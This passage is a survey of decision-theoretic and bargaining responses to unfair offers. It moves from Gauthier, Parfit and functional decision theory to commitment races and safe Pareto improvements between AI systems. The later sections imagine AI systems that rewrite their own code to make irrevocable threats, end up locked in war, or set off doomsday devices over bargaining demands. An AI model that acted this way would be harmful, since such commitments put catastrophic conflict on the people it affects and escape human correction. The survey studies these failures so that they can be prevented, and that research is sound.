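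The policy can't justify every refusal. If one of the ten proposers were instead dividing $1,000 and offered her $200, refusing would cost her far more than the $27 she has gained from the other nine. Gauthier makes this point about "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring disaster on the person who carried them out. A rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely it is to fail, because no benefit from the rest of her policy could make up for carrying it out.

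### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen defends sticking to plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasts a sophisticated chooser, who considers only plans she will want to follow when the time comes, with a resolute chooser, who adopts the best plan and follows it even if she would choose differently by considering only what was still to come.

McClennen rejects separability, the assumption that an agent must judge her remaining options as if she had just arrived, with no earlier plan. He rejects it on practical grounds. A sophisticated responder expects that she would accept $2, so she must either put up with low offers or pay for a contract that binds her to refuse them, while a resolute responder can get $5 without paying for one.

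A resolute responder who planned to refuse $2 will refuse it if nothing unforeseen has happened, even though her plan has gained her nothing on this occasion. The practical argument shows that resolute responders earn more on average, and Gauthier's 1984 view had the same support. He later abandoned that view because he thought a failed threat reveals the plan to have been a losing one. Anyone persuaded by that reason will have the same doubt about resolute choice here.

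### Rational irrationality

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he opens it, so he takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He then tells the robber, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee.

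Taking the drug is rational, but Parfit thinks what the man does under its influence is not. Gauthier objected that these crazy acts are useful because they help to convince the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers by supposing that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then beats his children because he loves them, which does no good. On Gauthier's older view, these acts would still be rational because they come from a useful disposition. Parfit finds that very hard to believe.

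Parfit makes a similar reply to the claim that accepting a policy means accepting the acts it requires. To deter proposers, the responder needs them to believe she would refuse a low offer, but she doesn't need to refuse one that has already arrived. If she does, Parfit would regard the refusal as an unwelcome side effect of a useful disposition.

Another of Parfit's examples also challenges Gauthier's idea of judging a threat by its whole policy. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The other protects his freedom by becoming disposed to ignore threats. One day, in a lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other man hands over a coconut. Suppose ignoring threats once saved the threatened man's life, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. Judged over his whole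 life, the disposition has benefited him, but Parfit thinks it would be absurd to die for a coconut because of benefits he has already received.

The responder who has collected $45 is in a similar position, though she has much less to lose. She keeps the $45 whether or not she takes the last $2. Gauthier can reply that if she had expected to reason this way, she couldn't have sincerely adopted the policy and would have earned only $20. Parfit can agree and still say that she should take the $2 if she can bring herself to.

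If she can't, she doesn't need to regret being the kind of person who refuses. Parfit compares her to a writer who cares so much about her books that she sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed. The writer believes that working this hard is irrational, because it is worse for her. But if she cared less, she would find her work boring and her life would go worse overall.

Parfit also rejects the argument that refusing must be rational because believing so would benefit the responder. He imagines a demon who rewards anyone who believes that an act is rational only if the person doing it is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. The reward wouldn't make the belief true.

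### The dispute over functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), the form of logical decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, also recommends refusing low offers when enough proposers predict the responder's answer. Unlike Gauthier's 1984 argument, it doesn't require the responder to have formed an intention beforehand. She can work out the best policy for the first time after seeing a $2 offer, and then follow it.

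Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT with cases in which agents who follow it do better. In one, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish information damaging to both her and her victim. Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects him to pay. A victim who follows CDT would pay to avoid the damage, so she starts the program, but she leaves a victim who follows FDT alone because he would refuse.

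Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that a policy of never paying blackmailers is no help to somebody who is already being blackmailed. Suppose this person could avoid ruin by paying $1, once. Schwarz thinks that of course they should pay. People who never pay may be less likely to be blackmailed, but this person can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. The same objection applies to the responder, who can no longer choose to receive $5.

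Schwarz also describes a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT advises him to have them. A man who followed CDT but had the same kind of father would stay childless and be happier. A defender of FDT can reply that this comparison is unfair because both men owe their existence to a father who followed FDT. If each father had used the same theory as his son, followers of CDT would be much less likely to exist.

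William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case in which the agent's life is at stake. The agent must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly kill the agent if taken, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted "right", so the agent knows where the bomb is. FDT still recommends taking the left box.

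MacAskill thinks this violates the basic principle that an agent who knows exactly what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result. By this principle, the responder should take the $2.

Defenders of FDT answer that the case looks so bad because it describes only the predictor's one mistake. An agent whose policy is to take the right-hand box always pays $100. An agent whose policy is to take the left-hand box pays nothing, but dies in the one case in a trillion trillion when the predictor is wrong. The second policy is better in advance unless the agent would pay more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid certain death. This reply shows that the policy is good, but it will not persuade anybody who thinks that an agent looking at a bomb should no longer care about the odds.

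MacAskill also denies that agents who follow FDT always do better, because who does better depends on which agents we compare. Among responders who have received a $2 offer, those who accept get $2 and those who refuse get nothing. But among all responders, including those who received $5, those who would refuse $2 do better on average.

He also argues that there may be no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's decision procedure or relying on an outward sign that correlates with it. A tiny change in how the predictor works could then reverse FDT's advice. This does little harm in the ultimatum game if the proposer's prediction can depend on the responder's decision procedure by degrees. The responder should switch from always accepting $2 to sometimes refusing it at the point where both policies are worth the same, so she loses almost nothing if she is slightly wrong about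 the proposer's chance of predicting her. But this doesn't explain how to measure the dependence when the proposer only has a hunch about her.

### What each side judges

The disagreement is partly about what we should assess for rationality first. MacAskill, like Parfit, is willing to assess acts and decision procedures separately, so he can agree that it may be best to be an agent who refuses and still call the refusal a mistake. The other views judge the act by first assessing something else.

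| View | What it assesses | What to do with the $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational irrationality | Acts and dispositions separately | Accept it |
| Gauthier's 1984 argument | The intention, when she formed it | Refuse it if she intended to |
| Gauthier's 1994 test | The commitment, compared with never having made one | Accept it after a single threat; refuse it if the wider policy still pays |
| Resolute choice | The plan | Refuse it if she planned to |
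| Changed preferences | What it pays her to want | Refuse it if she now prefers to |
| FDT | The decision procedure's policy | Refuse it often enough to deter |

The sides also disagree about what the responder may hold fixed when she asks what would have happened if she had chosen differently. *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) gives an example of getting this wrong. Someone has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect the money only by marking the correct total on a test. She knows that she is good at arithmetic, so before adding them she can truly say, "If I'm going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130." But it would be wishful thinking to mark $130 for that reason, because the total is $125 whatever she writes.

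Gibbard applies this to players who expect each other to reason correctly. A player may believe that if she is going to make a certain move, her opponent expects it. It doesn't follow that if she were to make a different move, he would have expected that one instead. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who confused these two claims could decide to drive straight, and if both drivers did so, they would crash.

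Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) can agree that the prizes are already settled, because nobody set the total by predicting her answer. They deny that an offer based on such a prediction is settled in the same way, whereas defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) treat both as settled.

In the case at the start of this section, the proposer misread the responder and would have offered her $2 whatever her procedure recommended. So even if offers can depend on a responder's procedure, that alone doesn't justify refusing. She must also give weight to the nine cases in ten in which a proposer would have read her correctly, although she knows that this isn't one of them. FDT requires her to do so. Gauthier stopped defending single threats because he came to think that a rational agent can't ignore what she has learned from the failure.

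## What happens when both sides punish and disagree about what is fair?

A responder may refuse an offer that the proposer sincerely thinks is fair. Suppose they are dividing $10. The proposer thinks the responder is due $5 and offers it, but she thinks she is due $5.50. If she treats his offer as an attempt to underpay her, she accepts it slightly less than 90% of the time, so he gets, on average, just under the $4.50 she thinks he deserves.

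She also averages just under $4.50. Each would get $5 if they agreed that $5 was fair, so the disagreement costs each of them about 50 cents. If she refused every offer she thought unfair, both would get nothing.

The cost grows with the disagreement. The table assumes that he offers $5 whatever she thinks.

| What she thinks she is due | Chance that she accepts $5 | Average for each player | Average amount destroyed |
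|---|---|---|---|
| $5.50 | 90% | $4.50 | $1 |
| $6 | 80% | $4 | $2 |
| $7 | 60% | $3 | $4 |
| $9 | 20% | $1 | $8 |

Two sides that each demand more than half can also save part of the money if one sometimes accepts the other's demand. In a comment on *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, two negotiators each demand $60 out of $100. If both reject, they get nothing. If one instead accepts the other's demand with a probability just under two thirds, the one who accepts averages about $26.67 and the other averages about $40.

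### Accepting less when the other side also loses

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes a general rule for disagreements about fairness. An agent may accept less than it considers fair, but only if the other side also gets less than it would from the deal the agent considers fair.

His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents that can read each other's code and make binding agreements. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Their totals are (12, 12) if both cooperate in every round and (8, 8) if neither ever does.

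Suppose the second agent offers to cooperate in three rounds if the first cooperates in all four. The totals would be (9, 14). The first agent would get 1 more than with no cooperation, but Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse. If it accepted, any agent that could read its code would offer it this deal instead of (12, 12).

Now suppose the second agent honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. If the first agent accepted that split, others would have a reason to adopt the same belief. But the first agent can safely accept (10, 11), because the second then gets less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing that (12, 12) was fair. The second can safely accept it too, because the first gets less than the 11 it would have got under (11, 13). Both do better than they would with (8, 8).

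To find such a deal, each agent prepares a list that starts with its own idea of the fair outcome. Each later entry is worse for both agents, and worse for the agent making the list than for the other. The first agent's list might be (12, 12), (11, 11.5), (10, 11), and the second's (11, 13), (10.5, 12), (10, 11). Both lists contain (10, 11), so the agents settle on it. If the lists share no entry, the agents don't cooperate. Yudkowsky suggests ending a list well before its entries get as bad as not cooperating.

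A punishment must leave the other side worse off in the end, counting any deals it can make elsewhere. A seller might think a buyer is offering too little for paperclips and respond by selling him only half as many at that price. This does not penalize the buyer if he can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

The rule doesn't define which outcome is fair. Utilities have no common scale, so a split of (12, 12) isn't meaningfully equal. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent has some way of identifying the fair outcome.

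The philosopher Stuart Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste without giving agents a reason to lie about their utility functions. Yudkowsky treats exaggerating one's fair share as the same problem, and aims to waste as little as possible without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate.

### Armstrong's alternative

In the comments on Yudkowsky's proposal, Armstrong suggests that each agent should get what the other thinks it is due. The second agent thinks the first is due 11, and the first thinks the second is due 12, so they get (11, 12). This is better for both than (10, 11). Neither agent can gain by exaggerating what it is due, because its own claim doesn't affect what it receives.

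| Outcome | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, according to the first agent | 12 | 12 |
| Fair, according to the second agent | 11 | 13 |
| Armstrong's solution | 11 | 12 |
| A deal that Yudkowsky's rule allows | 10 | 11 |
| No cooperation | 8 | 8 |

With $10 to divide, the responder might think the proposer is due $4.50, while the proposer thinks the responder is due $5. Each would get the amount the other thinks is fair, and the remaining 50 cents would be lost. One commenter suggests giving the leftover to a third agent, but that agent would then have a reason to bribe the others to disagree. And if everyone has to take part in the deal, there is nobody to give it to.

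Another commenter objects that Armstrong's solution gives a player no incentive to be generous. The proposer gets $4.50 whether he says the responder is due $5 or $1. If he is even slightly spiteful, or breaks ties by choosing whatever is worst for her, he says $1. The commenter calls such players "pirates", after a puzzle about pirates dividing treasure. A player could also blackmail the other by threatening to lower his estimate of what the other is due. Armstrong concedes this but thinks every bargaining system is open to such threats.

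Yudkowsky adds that a few exploitable agents could undermine the arrangement. Suppose everybody thinks $5 is fair, but a few people give in to any claim. Under Armstrong's solution, a player who claims $9 still gets $5 from most people and gets $9 from those few, so everyone has a reason to claim $9. When two players who claim $9 meet, each allows the other only $1, and $8 is lost.

Yudkowsky's rule avoids this by attaching a loss to each step away from fairness. The same effect appears when the players in the ultimatum game randomise. If the responder accepts $5 90% of the time, the proposer averages $4.50 whether he offers $5 or $5.50. He could offer $5.50 just under half the time without losing money, which would raise her average to almost $5. This is nearly Armstrong's outcome, but he gains nothing by doing so. If she accepts $5 only 88% of the time, he averages $4.40 by offering $5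 and $4.50 by offering $5.50. He then prefers to offer $5.50 as often as he can without rewarding her higher claim.

A larger penalty gives the other side more reason to be generous but wastes more when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. The commenter who raised the problem of pirates calls the penalties "training wheels". Agents that can reliably read each other's decision procedures could make the penalties tiny, and the result would be close to Armstrong's solution.

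### Answering an excessive demand

Suppose the responder demands $9 and will refuse anything less. A proposer who always gives in gets $1, and other responders learn that demanding $9 works. Yudkowsky suggests that the proposer offer $9 with a probability of at most about 55%, so that the responder's demand earns her less than $5 on average (5/9 is about 55.6%). For example, he could offer $9 half the time and otherwise offer $1, which she would refuse. She would average $4.50 and he would average 50 cents.

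This is the responder's acceptance rule with the roles reversed. If the proposer thinks $5 is fair, he agrees to a demand for *D* dollars with a probability just under 5/*D*. He agrees to a demand for $6 about 83% of the time and earns $3.33 on average. Like a responder who refuses at random, he must be bound to the result of the random draw.

Yudkowsky applies the same limit to a robot programmed to refuse anything below $9, if the proposer believes somebody designed it. If proposers always gave in to simple machines, responders could profit by becoming such machines. The limit doesn't apply to natural obstacles, so the proposer has to judge where the demand came from. If he mistakes a natural obstacle for a designed one, he loses about 45 cents on average without deterring anyone.

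When both sides follow these rules, neither gains from an unusual idea of fairness. If everyone else thinks a responder is due $5, she will accept $4 if she thinks she is due $4, and she will average less than $5 if she thinks she is due $6. Yudkowsky concludes that a shared idea of fairness works like a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

But this would stabilise any shared idea of fairness just as well, including an unequal one. Suppose everyone else thinks a responder is due only $3. A responder who thinks she is due $5 gets offers of $3, accepts just under five in seven of them, and averages about $2.14. She would do better by agreeing with everyone else.

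### Commitment races

Demanding $9 earns less than $5 only if the proposer follows such a rule. Someone who commits to the demand before learning that the proposer follows the rule may expect him to give in.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger for agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and gives in when it faces a credible threat. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

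An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed years earlier, because it can't be influenced by a commitment it doesn't know about. Two agents can therefore both commit first, like two drivers in a game of chicken who each throw away their steering wheel without seeing the other do it.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives an example in which two AI systems want the same resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it, but needs time to check what the other has done, so both may make the demand before either learns of the other's.

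Both systems can end up with nothing even if neither reasons badly. Suppose each can insist on 60% or take what the other leaves. If only one insists, it gets 60% and the other gets 40%. If neither insists, they split the resource evenly, and if both insist, they destroy it. If the other insists with probability *p*, insisting earns 60(1 − *p*) on average and not insisting earns 50 − 10*p*, so insisting is better when *p* is below 0.2. If each system thinks the probability is 0.1, both insist and get nothing.

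Each system could instead commit to demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni points out that the other system might exploit this by demanding more, knowing that the first would back down. Each may therefore prefer a commitment it can't revoke.

Agents can also end up fighting because both commit to resist unfairness. Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution gives, while the other defines it by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into war.

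The two solutions can differ considerably. Suppose two players are dividing $10, but the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains, gives each $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most they could get. The first could get $10 and the second $5, so they get two thirds of those amounts, about $6.67 and $3.33. If each insists on the solution that favours them, their demands add up to $11.67.

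Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully enough to foresee this and choose a better commitment, because waiting lets the other go first. They would do better if both waited and learned more, but each gains by committing early.

Another objection is that people rarely fight over demands of this kind. Kokotajlo answers that people can't commit themselves very well. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat would have been much more dangerous if she could have made herself carry it out. An AI system might be able to commit itself by changing its code, and might have less reason to care about its reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

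*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, proposed that an agent could resist the other agent's influence by committing itself before simulating that agent. Its author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. The more modest claim that remains is that the method can keep a slight overlap between two agents' demands from leading to disaster.

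### When does a fair policy work?

A common answer to commitment races is to make a fair demand and refuse unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the "Fair Policy" in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He argues that it solves the problem only if nearly all other bargainers adopt it, or if they choose their own policies in response to it.

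He doubts that nearly everyone will adopt it. Bargainers may have to commit before they can communicate. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so even highly capable agents may learn different methods if they have faced different opponents.

An agent following the Fair Policy also has little reason to expect the other agent to adjust its demand in response. It won't adjust its own demand because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the other may reason the same way. Suppose an agent commits to demand 80% because it thinks most others will give in. If it meets someone who follows the Fair Policy and thinks half is fair, they end up in conflict about three times in eight. The committed agent then gets slightly less than half on average, but it can no longer withdraw its demand.

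A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay argues that an agent could read the other agent's code, see that it would refuse a high demand, and ask for less. DiGiovanni replies that the same reasoning also applies to the agent making the high demand. If that agent commits first, the other can read its code and see that only a low demand is compatible with it.

Updateless choice doesn't remove the problem either. It can save an agent from a commitment that is bad only because the agent overlooked something, such as an impartial way to divide the gains. But two updateless agents may both ignore what they learn about each other's demands, because using that information would weaken their bargaining positions. Like the systems that could insist on 60%, each then insists if it thinks the other probably won't, and they may start with different estimates of how likely the other is to insist.

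DiGiovanni doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm, since more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But he claims that a fair policy alone can't rule out disastrous conflict.

He raises a similar objection to Yudkowsky's procedure with two lists. In his example, an AI system called Friendly shares human values and another called Clippy doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if they don't use the procedure, and it doesn't mind conflict much. It also expects Friendly to demand more if they do use the procedure, because the worst kind of conflict would no longer be possible. Clippy therefore refuses to take part.

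For example, suppose Clippy plans to demand 70% and thinks Friendly will give in nine times out of ten. If conflict is worth nothing to Clippy, it expects to get 63% on average. If it expects only 45% from the procedure, opting out looks better to Clippy, even if it has badly misjudged Friendly.

Friendly could try to reassure Clippy by promising not to demand more if Clippy takes part. But Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which is harder than checking what Friendly actually does.

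### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on what is fair may still be able to make their disagreement less destructive. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) ask whether people who bargain through representatives can, without estimating how the representatives will play, change their instructions so that nobody does worse than under the original ones.

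In the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, DiGiovanni defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the way agents bargain that makes them all better off whatever their original policies were. The basic idea is for agents to make conflict less harmful but bargain as if it were still as harmful as before. The center studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems and hopes to use safe Pareto improvements to do so.

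Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 70, so each would lose 20 on average. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) suggests a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as a war would. If bargaining fails and they hold the lottery instead of fighting, each gains 50 on average. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a possible historical precedent.

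Agents can write a similar agreement into programs. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a future AI system. One demands a 50% share for its values, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. Each agent could instead submit a program that makes the same demand but proposes a less destructive fight if the other refuses. If both programs propose this, the agents still fight for control, but neither uses the device.

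Another method is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something new for it to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what really matters. Suppose a company builds an AI system that hates a particular green triangle. Someone who would have threatened to destroy the company's factory can threaten to display the triangle instead. The system is equally likely to give in to either threat, but displaying the triangle costs slightly less than destroying the factory. The threatener therefore prefers to use the triangle, and if the threat fails, the factory survives.

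None of these changes requires the two sides to agree on a fair division. In principle they also leave each side's demands unchanged, so they don't make conflict more likely or either side easier to exploit.

### When would both sides agree to them?

An improvement may appeal to nobody even if everyone would benefit from adopting it together. In the territory example, a country that refuses to back down can expect 50 from the lottery instead of losing 20 in a war. It therefore has less reason to compromise, and the other country may reject the lottery because it expects tougher bargaining.

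One solution is for each side to join an agreement only if the other demands no more than it would have demanded without the agreement. DiGiovanni calls this "participation independence". This condition doesn't protect an agent from opponents who stay out of the agreement and bargain harder against those willing to join. The two sides may also want different improvements. One country might accept only a lottery based on each side's odds of winning a war, while the other insists on equal odds.

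In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study how far such improvements can reduce the losses when each player maximises its own expected utility. In their solution, the fallback that replaces conflict never gives an agent more than it could have got by conceding everything, so the agent has no reason to hold out for it.

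In the territory example, a country that concedes everything gets 0. If the countries agree that neither will fight or take the territory when bargaining fails, each also gets 0 instead of losing 20. Agents can offer a range of such fallbacks, which helps them find one that both accept.

The result guarantees that no agent does worse than it would by giving the other everything. This matters most when conflict is worse than surrender. For example, two nuclear powers would avoid annihilation if each preferred giving in to any demand over being destroyed. The guarantee adds nothing in the ultimatum game, because each player gets $0 after a refusal, the same as if they had given the other all the money.

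The Center on Long-Term Risk gives several conditions for the result. The agents must choose their policies independently. Each agent must either consider its own choice negligible evidence about the other's choice or ignore that evidence. Both must know that all commitments are credible, for instance because they can read each other's code. Neither can believe that offering the fallback will make the other bargain harder.

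The 2024 essay calls this last condition mild, because an opponent gains nothing by punishing someone for offering a fallback. But the research agenda cautions that an opponent might base its demands on whether an agent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, without examining the details. DiGiovanni also reports a flaw in one of the paper's algorithms: it offers the fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. He expects a conditional offer to fix this, but the formal argument still needs checking.

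He thinks the agents may not have to commit at the same time, although the case where one moves first needs more work. Each agent must also be able to verify what the other would have demanded in different circumstances, and Friendly had the same difficulty with Clippy. Surrogate goals might avoid this problem, because an opponent would only need to check that the agent had adopted the new goal and used it in all its bargaining.

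An agent may demand more because it expects an agreement, even if its demand doesn't depend on whether the opponent joins. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, an agent demands 60% whether or not its opponent takes part in a safe Pareto improvement, so its demand satisfies participation independence. But it would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the opponent wouldn't take part. If the opponent stays out, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely.

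For this reason, an agent may need to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Once it has the goal, it cares about the threats its demands may provoke. If it sets its demands earlier, it has less reason to keep them moderate, because it knows that threats will later target something it doesn't yet care about.

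## Is refusing an unfair offer a threat?

A responder who announces that she will refuse anything below $5 seems to be threatening the proposer. In July 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong pointed out that this is awkward for anyone who believes both that agents should refuse unfair offers and that they should never give in to threats. Suppose the proposer planned to offer $1 and keep $9. He wasn't trying to hurt the responder, and she committed to refusing only because she expected this to make him offer more. Why should he change his offer?

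The usual argument for never giving in to threats is that people stop making threats that don't work. In the question's example, someone tells their partner to wash the dishes at once or the relationship is over. This gets the dishes washed if the partner always gives in. Otherwise, the person has to back down or end the relationship over one load of dishes, so there is little point in making the threat. By the same reasoning, it seems the proposer should ignore the responder.

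One way out is to define a threat so that refusing an unfair offer isn't one.

### Where to draw the line

Schelling separates threats from statements about what a person would do anyway. Someone who says he will fight if attacked is only describing his incentives. Schelling is interested in threats to do something the threatener would have no incentive to do, either before or after the other side acts, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents.

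If the responder cares only about money, refusing $2 is a threat in this sense because it costs her $2. Refusing $8 because she wants $9 is a threat too. Leaving over the dishes is a threat if the person would rather stay and put up with them, but only a warning if they would rather go.

Under this definition, whether a refusal is a threat depends on the responder's feelings, not on how much she demands. A calm responder who refuses $2 is making a threat, but one angry enough to prefer nothing to $2 isn't. Battigalli and colleagues avoid this by defining threats in terms of money alone.

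By another definition, an agent makes a threat when it does something it wouldn't do if it couldn't influence the other side. Without that influence, a responder who cares only about money would accept $2 or $8, so refusing either is a threat. The two definitions differ if she acquires a taste for revenge in order to get better offers. She then prefers to refuse $2, so refusing no longer goes against her incentives and isn't a threat by the first definition. It is still a threat by the second, because she wouldn't have acquired the taste if it couldn't influence anybody. If she had always been vengeful, she would refuse $2 even without any influence, so refusing wouldn't be a threat by either definition.

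We could also compare the refusal with a case where the two players never met. The proposer would then have had nothing, so a refusal doesn't harm him. This distinguishes the responder from a mugger, whose victim would have been better off without the meeting. But by this comparison, a responder who demands $9 isn't threatening anyone either.

Several answers to the LessWrong question appeal to fairness instead. A responder who refuses $2 is holding out for her fair share, while one who refuses $8 is trying to get more than that. Most people would want this distinction, but the payoffs alone can't determine what is fair because utilities have no common scale. If one of two people dividing apples claims more because he is hungrier, the other can reply that he is also heavier, and both are then appealing to facts outside the game. A proposer who needs $8 to escape a ruinous debt might also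 have a good claim to more than half.

Whether the demand is fair also doesn't settle the dishes example. It may well be the partner's turn to wash them, but ending the relationship over it would still be out of proportion.

A related answer is that a threat is a consequence that society considers illegitimate. Someone who says "pay me or I'll hit you" is making a threat, but a homeowner who says she will call the police on burglars isn't. Where people expect even splits, refusing $2 is therefore acceptable but refusing $8 isn't. People are generally free to leave a partner, though many would disapprove of using this freedom to win an argument about chores. The definition's proponent admits that legitimacy is hard to define, and suggests asking whether the consequence makes society a better place to live in. Where the custom is itself unfair, a responder who asks for half may look like the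 one making threats.

| What makes it a threat | Refusing $2 | Refusing anything below $9 | Leaving over the dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes against the agent's own incentives | Threat | Threat | Threat if they would rather stay |
| The agent would act differently without influence | Threat | Threat | Threat if they would otherwise stay |
| It leaves the other worse off than if they had never met | No threat | No threat | Usually no threat |
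| It demands more than a fair share | No threat | Threat | Depends on whose turn it is |
| Society considers it illegitimate | No threat where half is customary | Threat where half is customary | Usually no threat |

The first two rows assume that the responder cares only about money and has not changed her preferences.

### Choosing threats before bargaining

How players divide the gains also depends on what happens if they don't agree. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining solution to cases in which the players can make threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe Nash's model as a two-stage game. In the first stage, each player chooses a threat without knowing the other's choice. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the players would get if both carried out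 their threats. In the second stage, they divide the gains over that point according to the Nash solution.

If they can pay each other and care only about money, they earn the largest total they can, *M*, and split the gain over the disagreement point equally. A player who would get *d*₁ there, against an opponent who would get *d*₂, ends up with

(*M* + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2

She gains 50 cents for each dollar she adds to her own disagreement payoff or removes from her opponent's. She would therefore choose a threat that costs her $1 more to carry out if it costs him $2 more.

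In the ultimatum game, the players divide the $10 equally if the disagreement point is a refusal, which leaves both with nothing. But a responder who cares only about money would accept a $2 offer. If that outcome is the disagreement point, the proposer already has $8 and the responder $2, so there is nothing left to gain and he keeps the $8. Anyone who says that her refusal is a threat and should count for nothing has in effect chosen this second disagreement point.

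*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example in which both players have a choice of threats. Two hot-dog vendors, whom we'll call Ann and Bob, each take a cart to the airport, where there are 80 customers, or to the beach, where there are 200. Ann makes $3 per customer and Bob makes $1. If they go to the same place, they split the customers equally. The table gives Ann's profit first.

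| | Bob goes to the airport | Bob goes to the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Ann goes to the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach, where Ann earns 300 and Bob earns 100. They could earn 680 in total if Bob went to the airport. Going to the beach is also each vendor's best threat, so they split the extra 280 equally. Ann gets 440 and Bob gets 240, so she pays him 160 to stay away from the beach.

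So far, neither vendor threatens to do anything they wouldn't do anyway. Now suppose Bob can also threaten to report both carts to a health inspector, who would close them for the day wherever they were. Bob would never want to do this, because he would lose his own income too. But the threat lowers the disagreement point to $0 for each vendor, so they split the $680 equally and Bob gets $340 instead of $240. If the inspector would also fine Ann $1,000, Bob would get $840 and Ann would end up $160 out of pocket.

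Nash's players must carry out their threats if they fail to agree. Abreu and Pearce show how a player might come to carry out a threat in bargaining that can last for many periods. The players earn something in each period until they sign a binding contract, and each has a small chance of being an obstinate type. As this chance approaches zero, a player can get almost the same share as in Nash's model by demanding that share and carrying out Nash's threat until the other player gives in. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) note that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in such repeated games than in Nash's original game.

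### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call the division in the vendors' example the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. Each player starts with half of the largest total they could earn together. The players then adjust these equal shares by imagining a competition in which each tries to beat the other by as much as possible. If Ann can guarantee a lead of *D* in that competition, she gets

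(*M* + *D*) / 2

and Bob gets the rest. Ann can guarantee a lead of 200 by going to the beach, so she gets 440. With the inspector available, Bob can cut her lead to 0.

Nash's solution and several others give the same payoffs as the CoCo value when two players can pay each other. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) likewise expect players to maximize their total payoff and divide it according to their power to threaten.

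In the minigame, the CoCo value gives each player 2. The responder can't stop the proposer from making a greedy offer, but she can stop him from getting ahead of her by refusing it. The CoCo value therefore supports the fair outcome, but only because it rewards her for being able to destroy both payoffs, just as it rewards Bob.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a researcher who writes as Diffractor looks for a way to avoid rewarding threats. Diffractor points out that under the CoCo value, people gain by inventing nastier ways to hurt each other. An option that a player doesn't care about, but that the opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, is worth $500 to that player.

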